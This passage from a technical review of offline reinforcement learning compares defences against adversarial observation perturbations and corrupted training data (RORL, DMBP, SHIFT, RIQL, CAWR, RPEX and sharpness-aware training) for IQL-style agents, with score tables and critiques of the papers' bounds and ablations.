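$$\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[w(s,a)\log\pi_\phi(a|s) - c\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D\big(\pi_\phi(\cdot|s),\pi_\phi(\cdot|\hat s)\big)\Big],$$

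where $D$ is a distance between action distributions and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. The weights multiply only the imitation term, so their size changes how strongly $c$ acts. In the four-action state ($Q$ = 0, 1, 2 and 4, $V = 3.25$), the average weight is 0.64 for exponential weights with $\beta=1$, 2.38 with $\beta=3$, and 0.20 for squared-advantage weights with $\eta=1$. The same $c$ would therefore smooth the squared-advantage policy about three times as strongly as the exponential one with $\beta=1$, and the squared weights might look more robust for that reason alone. Dividing each set of weights by its average would remove this difference.

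### DMBP: estimating the true state before acting

*DMBP* (Yang and Xu, 2024) leaves the policy unchanged and corrects its input. A diffusion model receives the observed state, the agent's last action and its own estimates of the previous four states. It starts from the observation instead of pure noise and removes a small amount of noise in up to ten steps. It does this 50 times in parallel, and the agent acts on the average of the results.

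Each estimate becomes part of the input for the next, so errors can build up. To limit this, Yang and Xu train the model on its own estimates over two to six consecutive steps, depending on the robot. When they used the usual training method on Hopper, with only recorded states as history, errors accumulated badly.

The DMBP experiments used five trained agents: BCQ, CQL, TD3+BC, RORL and diffusion Q-learning, which uses a diffusion model as its policy. They did not include IQL. The table gives each agent's average score over the three medium-replay datasets, first alone and then with DMBP. Each coordinate could shift by 0.10 on HalfCheetah and Hopper and by 0.15 on Walker2d.

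| Agent | True states | Uniform noise | Largest action change | Lowest $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | 57.0 | 22.4 → 54.7 | 10.3 → 36.8 | 5.9 → 28.4 |
| CQL | 74.6 | 58.8 → 73.5 | 26.9 → 71.3 | 63.4 → 70.7 |
| TD3+BC | 70.3 | 36.2 → 65.3 | 14.0 → 57.1 | 23.4 → 67.2 |
| Diffusion Q-learning | 78.8 | 45.5 → 77.6 | 13.1 → 46.3 | 45.1 → 56.4 |
| RORL | 86.2 | 70.2 → 84.5 | 52.0 → 83.4 | 71.5 → 85.3 |

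Under noise, every agent with DMBP scores at least 93 percent of what it scores with true states. Results on expert data are less consistent. On expert HalfCheetah data with shifts of only 0.05, the action-change attack cuts RORL's score from 108.5 to 14.1, and DMBP raises it to 54.3. On expert Hopper data under the lowest-$Q$ attack, DMBP lowers RORL's score from 79.8 to 59.4. Expert data contain few stumbles, so the denoiser may have little basis for estimating the state once the robot has left its usual gait.

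The attacks were also fairly weak. Yang and Xu adapted them to the defence by cleaning 20 random false states and giving the agent the most harmful result, but they did not use gradients to find more harmful states. In the RORL experiments, using gradients lowered the Walker2d score under the lowest-$Q$ attack from 71.0 to 43.3. The lowest-$Q$ attack as Yang and Xu write it also evaluates $Q$ in the false state instead of the true one. This probably explains why it did less damage than the action-change attack to every unprotected agent except BCQ.

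### Comparing the defences

Scores from the RORL and DMBP papers aren't comparable. For RORL, Yang and colleagues attacked agents trained on "medium" data and measured shifts in normalised coordinates, whereas for DMBP, Yang and Xu used raw coordinates and mostly other datasets. Only the comparisons within the DMBP paper match in task and attack size. Under the action-change attack in that paper, CQL with DMBP keeps 96 percent of the score it gets with true states, and RORL without DMBP keeps 60 percent.

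This probably understates what smoothing can do. Yang and Xu used the suggested settings for each dataset, and *RORL* gives settings for large perturbations only for the three "medium" datasets. RORL therefore presumably trained with shifts of 0.01 or less on medium-replay data.

The choice of agent still matters when the input is cleaned. With the same denoiser and the same type of attack, diffusion Q-learning keeps 59 percent of the score it gets with true states and BCQ keeps 65 percent, while CQL and RORL keep over 95 percent. The two agents that sample actions from a generative model recover least, so IDQL and AlignIQL, which also sample this way, may also recover poorly. But the five agents also differ in how they learn values, so the gap can't be attributed to how they choose actions.

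DMBP would be easy to combine with any of IQL's weightings because it needs no change to the agent. With decision-time weighting, the behaviour model, $Q$ and $V$ would all receive the cleaned state. But squared-advantage weighting helps most against isolated extreme values of $Q$, and a denoiser may already remove these by moving the observation back towards the data. The denoiser may leave plausible false states, but the weighting helps little against those.

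None of these studies varies the weighting and the defence separately. *RORL* adds smoothing to IQL with one weighting, Yang and Xu change the whole agent, and Nguyen and colleagues defend only TD3+BC. A first test would need only four agents: IDQL's highest-$Q$ rule and AlignIQL's closest-to-$V$ rule, each with and without DMBP. All four would share the same value networks, diffusion policy and number of candidates. If the closest-to-$V$ rule performed better only without DMBP, the rule and DMBP's denoising would be substitutes.

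### Errors that persist through an episode

A denoiser's performance also depends on the kind of error. Yang and Xu derive their training loss by assuming that the agent knows its first state exactly. A badly calibrated sensor breaks that assumption because it shifts every observation, including the first, by the same amount. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (Ada, Martius and colleagues, 2025) studies this case, with an unknown offset that stays constant within an episode and changes between episodes.

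Their method, FORL, uses the changes between consecutive observations, because subtracting one observation from the next cancels a constant offset. If a robot in a maze moves north three steps and then hits a wall, it must have started three steps south of some wall, whatever its position sensor reads. A diffusion model turns such sequences of actions and changes into candidate states, and a forecast based on earlier offsets helps choose among them. Ada and colleagues report consistent gains over their baselines.

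### Training against worst-case observations

Smoothing makes an agent act similarly in similar states, but it doesn't teach the agent to avoid places where a small mistake has serious consequences. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo et al., 2025) illustrates this with two bridges over a deep valley, one short and narrow, the other longer and wide. In fog the agent should take the wide bridge, and to learn this, it must account for future false observations in its values.

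Earlier methods trained the agent and an adversary in turn, which roughly doubled the number of environment steps. Nakanishi and colleagues remove the adversary's separate training. The adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's, so its value function is the agent's with the sign reversed. They also replace the hard choice of the single worst $\hat s$ with a penalty for departing from a prior distribution $p$ over the allowed states. If that penalty is the KL divergence and the agent's entropy bonus is left out, the adversary becomes

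$$\nu(\hat s|s) \propto p(\hat s|s)\,\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|\hat s)}[Q(s,a)]\Big).$$

This is the same exponential weighting as in advantage-weighted regression, but applied to false states, and it favours the ones that lead to bad actions.

Nakanishi and colleagues leave offline learning out of scope. Adapting their idea to IQL would be difficult because the value targets would have to include the actions that the policy takes on false observations. IQL's values would then depend on the extracted policy, and $Q$ would again need to be accurate for actions missing from the dataset. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* avoids the limits of fixed data by continuing to train online, but it trains against perturbed actions rather than false observations.

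### SHIFT: false observations that change the meaning

All the attacks described so far keep each number in the observation close to its true value. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) drops that limit. Its attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model trained on normal play to generate a plausible next image. The gradient of the agent's $Q$ in the true state steers the image towards one that causes a bad action, and a second network keeps it realistic. SHIFT-O continues from the true history and, in a driving task, might remove a pedestrian from a crossing. SHIFT-I continues from the false history, so the agent sees a consistent but false sequence of images, such as a drive in which it has already passed the crossing.

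Sun and colleagues argue that earlier defences succeeded because norm-bounded attacks hardly change what an image means. Their results on Freeway, an Atari game in which an unattacked agent scores 34.1, fit that explanation. An agent with a diffusion-based defence called DP-DQN kept between 28.5 and 30.8 points under seven norm-bounded attacks, but only 21.8 under SHIFT-O and 10.6 under SHIFT-I. They also tested DMBP on a driving task with continuous actions, using an agent trained with PPO:

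| Attack | PPO alone | PPO with DMBP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3 | 22.5 |
| Largest action change | 2.7 | 16.8 |
| SHIFT-O at every step | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| SHIFT-I at every step | 0.8 | 2.5 |

DMBP recovers about two thirds of the loss from the norm-bounded attack and almost none of the loss from SHIFT. On Freeway, an agent with DMBP lost 35 percent of its score to SHIFT-O and 44 percent to SHIFT-I, less than the drop of over 50 percent that the paper highlights. SHIFT requires an attacker who knows the true state, the agent's policy and its defences.

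### What small perturbations can test

Most offline tests shift each coordinate of a robot's state by a small amount, often around 0.1, which is a tenth of a standard deviation if the coordinates are normalised. The robot's leg is still roughly where the agent observes it, so the right action is usually almost the same. These shifts are a reasonable model of sensor noise, and they test whether an agent overreacts to changes that should hardly matter. Smoothing and denoising both rely on the true state being close to the observed one, or on the recent history revealing it.

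SHIFT removes that support. Neither a smoother policy nor a different weighting can help when the false state calls for a different action. The SHIFT experiments used agents trained online, mostly on images, so they don't show how much performance an IQL agent with numerical observations would lose. But they do show that a good score inside a small box is little evidence of how an agent will handle plausible false states outside it.

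Researchers could test this on D4RL without training an image generator, for instance by giving the robot its own observations from ten steps earlier. Each observation would often be far outside the usual box, but it would be a realistic state from the same gait, so a rule that detects only extreme values of $Q$ would miss it.

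## Experiments with corrupted states in the training data

False states can also harm the agent during training. If the dataset records a state $s$ as $\hat s$, IQL fits $Q$ and $V$ at the wrong state, computes the action's weight from those values, and trains the policy to take the recorded action when it observes $\hat s$. The agent has then learned from wrong weights and wrong examples, even if it later observes every state correctly.

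Corrupted states can make every weighting fail in the two-torque task, where a torque of +1 is worth $x$ and a torque of −1 is worth $-x$. Suppose the behaviour policy always chose correctly, but 30 percent of the transitions recorded at $x = 0.5$ really come from $x = -0.5$. Those transitions contain the torque −1, with a true value of 0.5. IQL therefore learns $Q = 0.5$ for both torques and $V = 0.5$, so every advantage is zero. Exponential, expectile and squared-advantage weighting each give all these transitions the same weight, and a policy fitted by squared error outputs $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ instead of 1. The misplaced actions were good in the state where they were taken, so their values don't reveal the corruption.

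### How IQL compares with other offline methods

In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2024) altered 30 percent of the transitions in D4RL's medium-replay datasets. They corrupted states, actions, rewards and next states ("dynamics corruption" in the paper) in separate experiments. Random corruption shifted each coordinate of a state by up to one standard deviation, more than three times the largest shift in the RORL attacks. They evaluated every agent with true states. The table gives normalised scores under random corruption, averaged over the three locomotion robots.

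| Method | States | Actions | Rewards | Next states | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation without weights | 21.5 | 25.7 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 23.7 |
| EDAC | 1.0 | 77.1 | 15.2 | 0.7 | 23.5 |
| CQL | 23.7 | 50.8 | 57.6 | 9.9 | 35.5 |
| Sparse Q-learning | 3.3 | 64.1 | 42.6 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| IQL | 33.5 | 63.3 | 59.1 | 18.6 | 43.6 |
| RIQL | 39.4 | 72.7 | 70.5 | 57.6 | 60.0 |

IQL had the best average of the existing methods, which don't include RIQL, the group's own modification of IQL. But corrupted states hurt IQL badly. On HalfCheetah, it scored 21.4 with corrupted states and about 42 with corrupted actions or rewards. In the AntMaze tests, the noise was smaller and affected only 20 percent of the transitions, yet IQL averaged 4.8 with corrupted states and 49.0 with corrupted actions.

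IQL's lead also depends on the attack. When an adversary used gradient descent to choose false states with low $Q$ values, CQL averaged 48.3 and IQL 34.4.

Comparing IQL with unweighted imitation best shows whether the weights used in policy extraction help. On HalfCheetah with randomly corrupted states, unweighted imitation scores 33.4, 12 points more than IQL. On the medium-expert datasets, it averages 70.2 over the three robots, compared with 55.1 for IQL. In these cases IQL would probably have done better by ignoring its values and copying the data. The weights still help on the corrupted medium-replay data from Walker2d and Hopper, which contain many poor actions.

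### Is supervised policy learning the reason?

Yang and colleagues attribute IQL's resilience mainly to the way it trains its policy, which is supervised learning on recorded actions. Their evidence is an ablation on Hopper and Walker2d in which they corrupted all four parts of the data at once, each at a rate of 10 percent. They compared standard IQL with three variants:

- IQL with $\tau = 0.5$, so that $V$ is an ordinary mean;
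- a version without expectiles, which learns $Q$ from the policy's own next action and weights recorded actions by $\exp(Q(s,a) - Q(s,\pi(s)))$;
- a version that keeps IQL's value losses but trains the policy only to maximise $Q(s,\pi(s))$.

The first two scored lower than standard IQL, so expectiles help. The third fell almost to zero, far below plain imitation. It kept IQL's value losses, so the collapse must come from how the policy was trained.

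This is good evidence that policy extraction matters, but it doesn't show that advantage weighting protects IQL. Unlike the gradient method that Park and colleagues tested, the third variant has no penalty for choosing actions outside the data, so it can learn to choose any action whose value is overestimated. It might also have failed on clean data, which the ablation didn't test. Sparse Q-learning also trains its policy by weighted imitation, yet it averages 3.3 with corrupted states, so supervised policy learning can't be sufficient by itself.

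### The bound for corrupted data

The same paper bounds how much return IQL loses. Let $\pi$ be the policy it would extract from clean data and $\tilde\pi$ the policy it extracts from $N$ transitions of which some are corrupt. With $\beta = 1$,

$$V_{\pi} - V_{\tilde\pi} \le \frac{\sqrt{2M}\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\big(\sqrt{\epsilon_1}+\sqrt{\epsilon_2}\big) + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{M\zeta}{N}}.$$

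Here $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ measure how well the policy network fits its weighted targets on clean and on corrupted data. The last term is the cost of corruption itself, where

$$\zeta = \sum_{i=1}^N \big(2\zeta_i + \log\zeta_i'\big).$$

For each transition, $\zeta_i$ limits how far corrupted rewards and next states can move the target for $Q$. $\zeta_i'$ is the largest factor by which the action probabilities in the corrupted data differ from the behaviour policy's at the recorded state. Corrupted states and actions enter only through the logarithm of $\zeta_i'$.

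The theorem also assumes that IQL has learned the optimal $V$ despite training only on corrupted data, and that the data cover the states and actions that the ideal policies visit. $M$ is the largest ratio of how often those policies visit a state-action pair to how often the data contain it.

Yang and colleagues conclude that IQL is robust because the last term of the bound vanishes as the dataset grows, provided that $\zeta$ grows more slowly than $N$. Their experiments don't meet that condition. If 30 percent of all transitions are corrupt, $\zeta$ grows in proportion to $N$ and the term does not shrink. The term is also very large. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is informative only if $M\zeta/N$ is below 0.0001, because no policy can lose more than $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.

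A more basic problem with the treatment of states is that $\zeta_i'$ is infinite whenever the data lack some action that $\mu$ could have taken in a recorded state. With continuous states and actions, this happens at practically every transition, corrupt or not. The theorem therefore strictly applies only to small discrete tasks with plenty of data.

*Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) proves an error bound for a modified online Q-learning algorithm when each observed reward and next state may be arbitrarily wrong with a small probability. The bound includes a term that grows with that probability, and the paper describes this term as unavoidable.

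### The three changes in RIQL

Robust IQL (RIQL) keeps the exponential weights but changes their inputs. First, it normalises all states using the mean and standard deviation of the corrupted dataset, which gives the coordinates similar scales.

Second, it replaces the squared error in the loss for $Q$ with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. A corrupted next state can put a very inaccurate $V(s')$ into the target for $Q$. Under squared error, the gradient with respect to $Q$ grows in proportion to the error, whereas under the Huber loss it stops growing beyond a threshold.

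Third, RIQL trains three or five $Q$ networks and uses a low quantile of their estimates. With five networks and a quantile of 0.25, this is the second-lowest estimate. The networks tend to disagree more about corrupted transitions. If they estimate 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for one action, RIQL uses 2 instead of the mean, 3. At $\beta = 3$, this reduces the action's weight by a factor of 20 if $V$ stays the same. Standard IQL also penalises disagreement by taking the lower of two estimates, but with corrupted next states this drove the values down without limit in some runs.

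RIQL scores 39 points higher than IQL when next states are corrupted, but only 6 points higher when the states themselves are corrupted. In a separate ablation, normalisation helped against all four kinds of corruption, the quantile mainly against corrupted states and actions, and the Huber loss mainly against corrupted rewards and next states. Yang and colleagues tuned RIQL's settings for each robot and type of corruption, but used the same settings for IQL throughout ($\tau = 0.7$ and $\beta = 3$).

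RIQL's 6-point gain over IQL is small enough that it could disappear in a rerun. Two later papers repeated the test with randomly corrupted states: *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* and *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Xu and Chen, 2025). IQL's average over the robots is similar in all three papers (33.5, 35.3 and 34.7), though its Walker2d score ranges from 8.7 to 27.2. RIQL averages 39.4, 43.4 and 33.5, so it has no advantage over IQL in one of the three papers.

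Conditioning on history seems to help more. The decision transformer, which predicts each action from a sequence of earlier states, actions and returns, averaged 51.1 with randomly corrupted states in the original comparison. It can use the surrounding steps to infer the information missing from a single corrupt record.

### Changing the policy's loss and its examples

RIQL keeps the squared error used to fit the policy network to the recorded actions, while *CAWR* (Hu, 2025) changes it. *CAWR* uses "corruption" to mean poor actions in ordinary data, so it includes no experiments with altered states, but its argument also applies to altered states.

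Advantage-weighted regression with a Gaussian policy of fixed spread minimises $w\,\|a-\pi(s)\|^2$, and the pull of an example grows with its distance from the policy's current output. A bad action far from the good ones therefore has a strong effect even if its weight is small. If a share $\epsilon$ of the actions in a state are poor, Hu bounds the resulting shift in the policy's output by

$$\frac{\epsilon\;\mathbb{E}_{a^-}\big[w\,|a^- - \pi^+(s)|\big]}{\mathbb{E}_a[w]},$$

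where $a^-$ is a poor action and $\pi^+$ is the policy fitted to the good actions alone. CAWR replaces the square with the absolute error, the Huber loss or one of two new functions whose pull fades with distance.

In the two-torque example with misplaced transitions, minimising the absolute error succeeds, although every weighting failed. The minimiser is the median, and since 70 percent of the recorded torques are +1, the policy outputs +1. This works only while the misplaced actions are a minority, and the policy would also fail to output a good action that is rare in the data.

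CAWR's other change is to sample high-advantage transitions more often when training the policy, while $Q$ and $V$ still learn from uniform samples. The main versions sample in proportion to an exponential of the advantage and then apply the same exponential as a weight. Apart from the cap on weights, this has the same effect as doubling $\beta$.

On the medium Hopper dataset, with the advantages learned in advance and held fixed, the squared loss scored 59.1, the absolute error 61.3 and the most forgiving new function 76.2. Prioritised sampling raised the squared loss's score to between 64 and 89, depending on the rule. The most forgiving function reached 96.0 with one of the six rules but fell to between 30 and 52 with three others. On medium-expert HalfCheetah data, the whole improvement came from prioritised sampling, which raised the squared loss's score from 62.6 to 92.6. Without it,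 the absolute error scored 59.1.

These scores are the best each run had reached so far, which favors methods with erratic results. The comparison also needs a control that runs ordinary AWR with twice the $\beta$.

*Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (Pandian and Baheri, 2025) computes weights without using value estimates. It trains a classifier $d$ to distinguish a small set of verified trajectories from the main dataset. Each trajectory in the main dataset gets the weight $d/(1-d)$, clipped between 0.001 and 2, which estimates how much more common it would be in clean data. In principle, this weight could be used to detect a good action recorded at the wrong state, because that combination would look unusual even though its advantage would look normal.

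The error bound doesn't depend on the share $\alpha$ of corrupt trajectories, provided the upper clip is at least $1/(1-\alpha)$. A clip of 2 covers shares up to one half. The experiments go up to 100 percent, where the main dataset contains no clean trajectories and the theory no longer applies. With noise of 0.05 standard deviations on the states, the method's return on Walker2d stayed between 6,000 and 6,500 at every level of corruption, while that of unweighted imitation fell from 6,500 to 4,500.

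The verified set contained 20 percent of the expert trajectories. Imitating that set alone might also have done well, but Pandian and Baheri don't include this baseline.

Reweighting has also helped in larger robot models, though the tests did not corrupt states. *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (2026) gives less weight to actions whose recorded consequences are hard to identify. With several kinds of corruption combined, the method's success rate fell by 6.8 percentage points on one benchmark and 9.8 on another, compared with 12.9 and 17.8 for ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

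### Squared-advantage weights on corrupted data

The experiments with RPEX, the method in *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*, come closest to directly comparing exponential and squared-advantage weights under corruption. The paper's first author, He, also led the AlignIQL paper. The agent learns offline from corrupted data, then continues online. Online, it observes true states, but half of the stored experience is corrupted before the agent learns from it.

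In an ablation, squared-advantage weights with $\eta = 3$ made RPEX significantly more robust to corrupted states. Exponential weights did better with corrupted actions, rewards or next states.

One possible reason is that squared-advantage weighting gives almost no weight to a recorded action whose value a false state has greatly inflated, whereas exponential weighting gives it a large weight. But corrupted next states also inflate some values, and exponential weighting performed better in that case, so this can't be the full explanation.

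The RPEX paper measures the kurtosis of the offline policy, a statistic that is high when a distribution often produces extreme values and is 0 for a normal distribution on the scale used here. For IQL trained on Hopper data, it was about 0.3 when the data was clean and much higher after corruption. RIQL's policy had heavier tails than IQL's, even though RIQL had made the targets for $Q$ less extreme.

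Heavy tails matter little when the agent always takes its most likely action, as in the offline evaluations. They matter when it explores by sampling, because it then tries bad actions more often. RPEX keeps the offline policy fixed, trains a second policy online, and draws one candidate action from each. It chooses between them with probabilities proportional to

$$\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big) + \kappa\,\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\pi(a|s)},$$

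with the fraction clipped between −10,000 and 100. The second term penalises actions that are both rare under their own policy and worse than $V$.

The formula doesn't follow from the paper's derivation, which puts the second term inside the exponential. When that term is outside the exponential, the sum can be negative and so can't be a probability. For example, with $\kappa = 0.1$, an action with an advantage of −1 and a probability density of 0.01 contributes −10.

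With corrupted states, RPEX ended at an average of 42.0 when it started from RIQL, compared with 30.8 for the same method without the penalty. Most of the difference comes from Hopper. RPEX used squared-advantage weights only in these state-corruption runs, so the gain reflects both the weights and the penalty. RPEX didn't improve on the RIQL policy it started from, which averaged 43.4 before online training.

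### Sharpness-aware training

Xu and Chen change the optimiser to sharpness-aware minimisation and keep the losses and the weights the same. They suspect that corrupted data lead training to sharp minima, where a small change in the network's parameters raises the loss steeply. Sharpness-aware minimisation favours flatter minima. At each step it computes the gradient $g$ of the loss, moves the parameters a distance $\rho$ uphill to $\theta + \rho\,g/\|g\|$, and updates the original $\theta$ with the gradient computed at that new point.

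With random noise on 30 percent of the states in HalfCheetah data, this raised IQL's score from 21.0 to 33.3 and RIQL's from 26.0 to 33.7, over three seeds. IQL improved in all twelve combinations of robot and corruption tested. RIQL got worse in four of them, including a drop from 60.4 to 49.8 on Hopper.

They applied the method only to the $V$ network. In an ablation with RIQL on HalfCheetah, this raised the average score from 26.0 to 29.0, while applying it to the policy or to $Q$ alone lowered the score to about 23. For any given state, $V$ cancels out of the ideal exponential policy, so a better $V$ must help mainly by improving the targets for $Q$ and changing how much each state counts in training.

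The improved HalfCheetah scores almost exactly match the 33.4 that Yang and colleagues report for unweighted imitation. Flatter minima may therefore have only undone the harm from bad value estimates on that task. On Hopper, the method raised IQL's score from 58.4 to 73.2, far above unweighted imitation, so the value estimates must have been useful there.

### Where each remedy acts

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduce TRACER in *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions*. TRACER learns a distribution of values for each action and gives uncertain transitions less influence on the value loss. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ADG*, repair the dataset before training. Their diffusion model first learns to detect corrupted records, then a second model, trained on the other records, reconstructs the corrupted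 ones from neighbouring steps. Deleting the corrupted records instead didn't fully restore performance, especially with small datasets.

| Remedy | What it changes |
|---|---|
| ADG | The dataset |
| RIQL's normalisation | The input to every network |
| RIQL's Huber loss; TRACER | The value functions |
| RIQL's low quantile | The value functions and, through them, the weights |
| Sharpness-aware training | The optimiser for $V$ |
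| Density ratios; squared-advantage weights in RPEX | The weights |
| CAWR's prioritised sampling | How often each action is imitated, which acts like a weight |
| CAWR's losses | The pull of each weighted example on the policy |
| RPEX's penalty | The choice between two policies during exploration |

### Why this is weak evidence about attacks on the finished agent

All the agents trained on corrupted states in this section observed true states when they acted, so their scores don't measure how they respond to false observations. The bound doesn't cover this either, because it compares two policies that both receive the true state.

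A perfect remedy for corrupted data would recover the policy that IQL learns from clean data, which is as vulnerable to false observations as any other IQL policy. A remedy can even increase this vulnerability. In the two-torque example, minimizing squared error on the corrupted data gives a torque of 0.4 at $x = 0.5$ and, if the corruption is symmetric, −0.4 at $x = -0.5$. If the agent observes one state in place of the other, its torque changes by 0.8. Minimizing absolute error restores the correct torques of +1 and −1, so the agent acts better when it observes the true state, but the same false observation then changes its torque by 2.

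Robustness to attacks doesn't carry over to corrupted training data either. In the RORL experiments, EDAC averaged 95.1 on Walker2d when random noise affected its observations at decision time. It scored −0.2 when trained on data with corrupted states. The datasets and noise levels differed, but it is hard to attribute such a large gap to those differences alone. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about DMBP, which needs clean data to train its denoiser.

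The RPEX ablation is also limited as evidence for squared-advantage weighting. The squared rule can fail at decision time when the agent computes $V$ from a false observation, but the agent never does this if the weights are used only to train the policy network.
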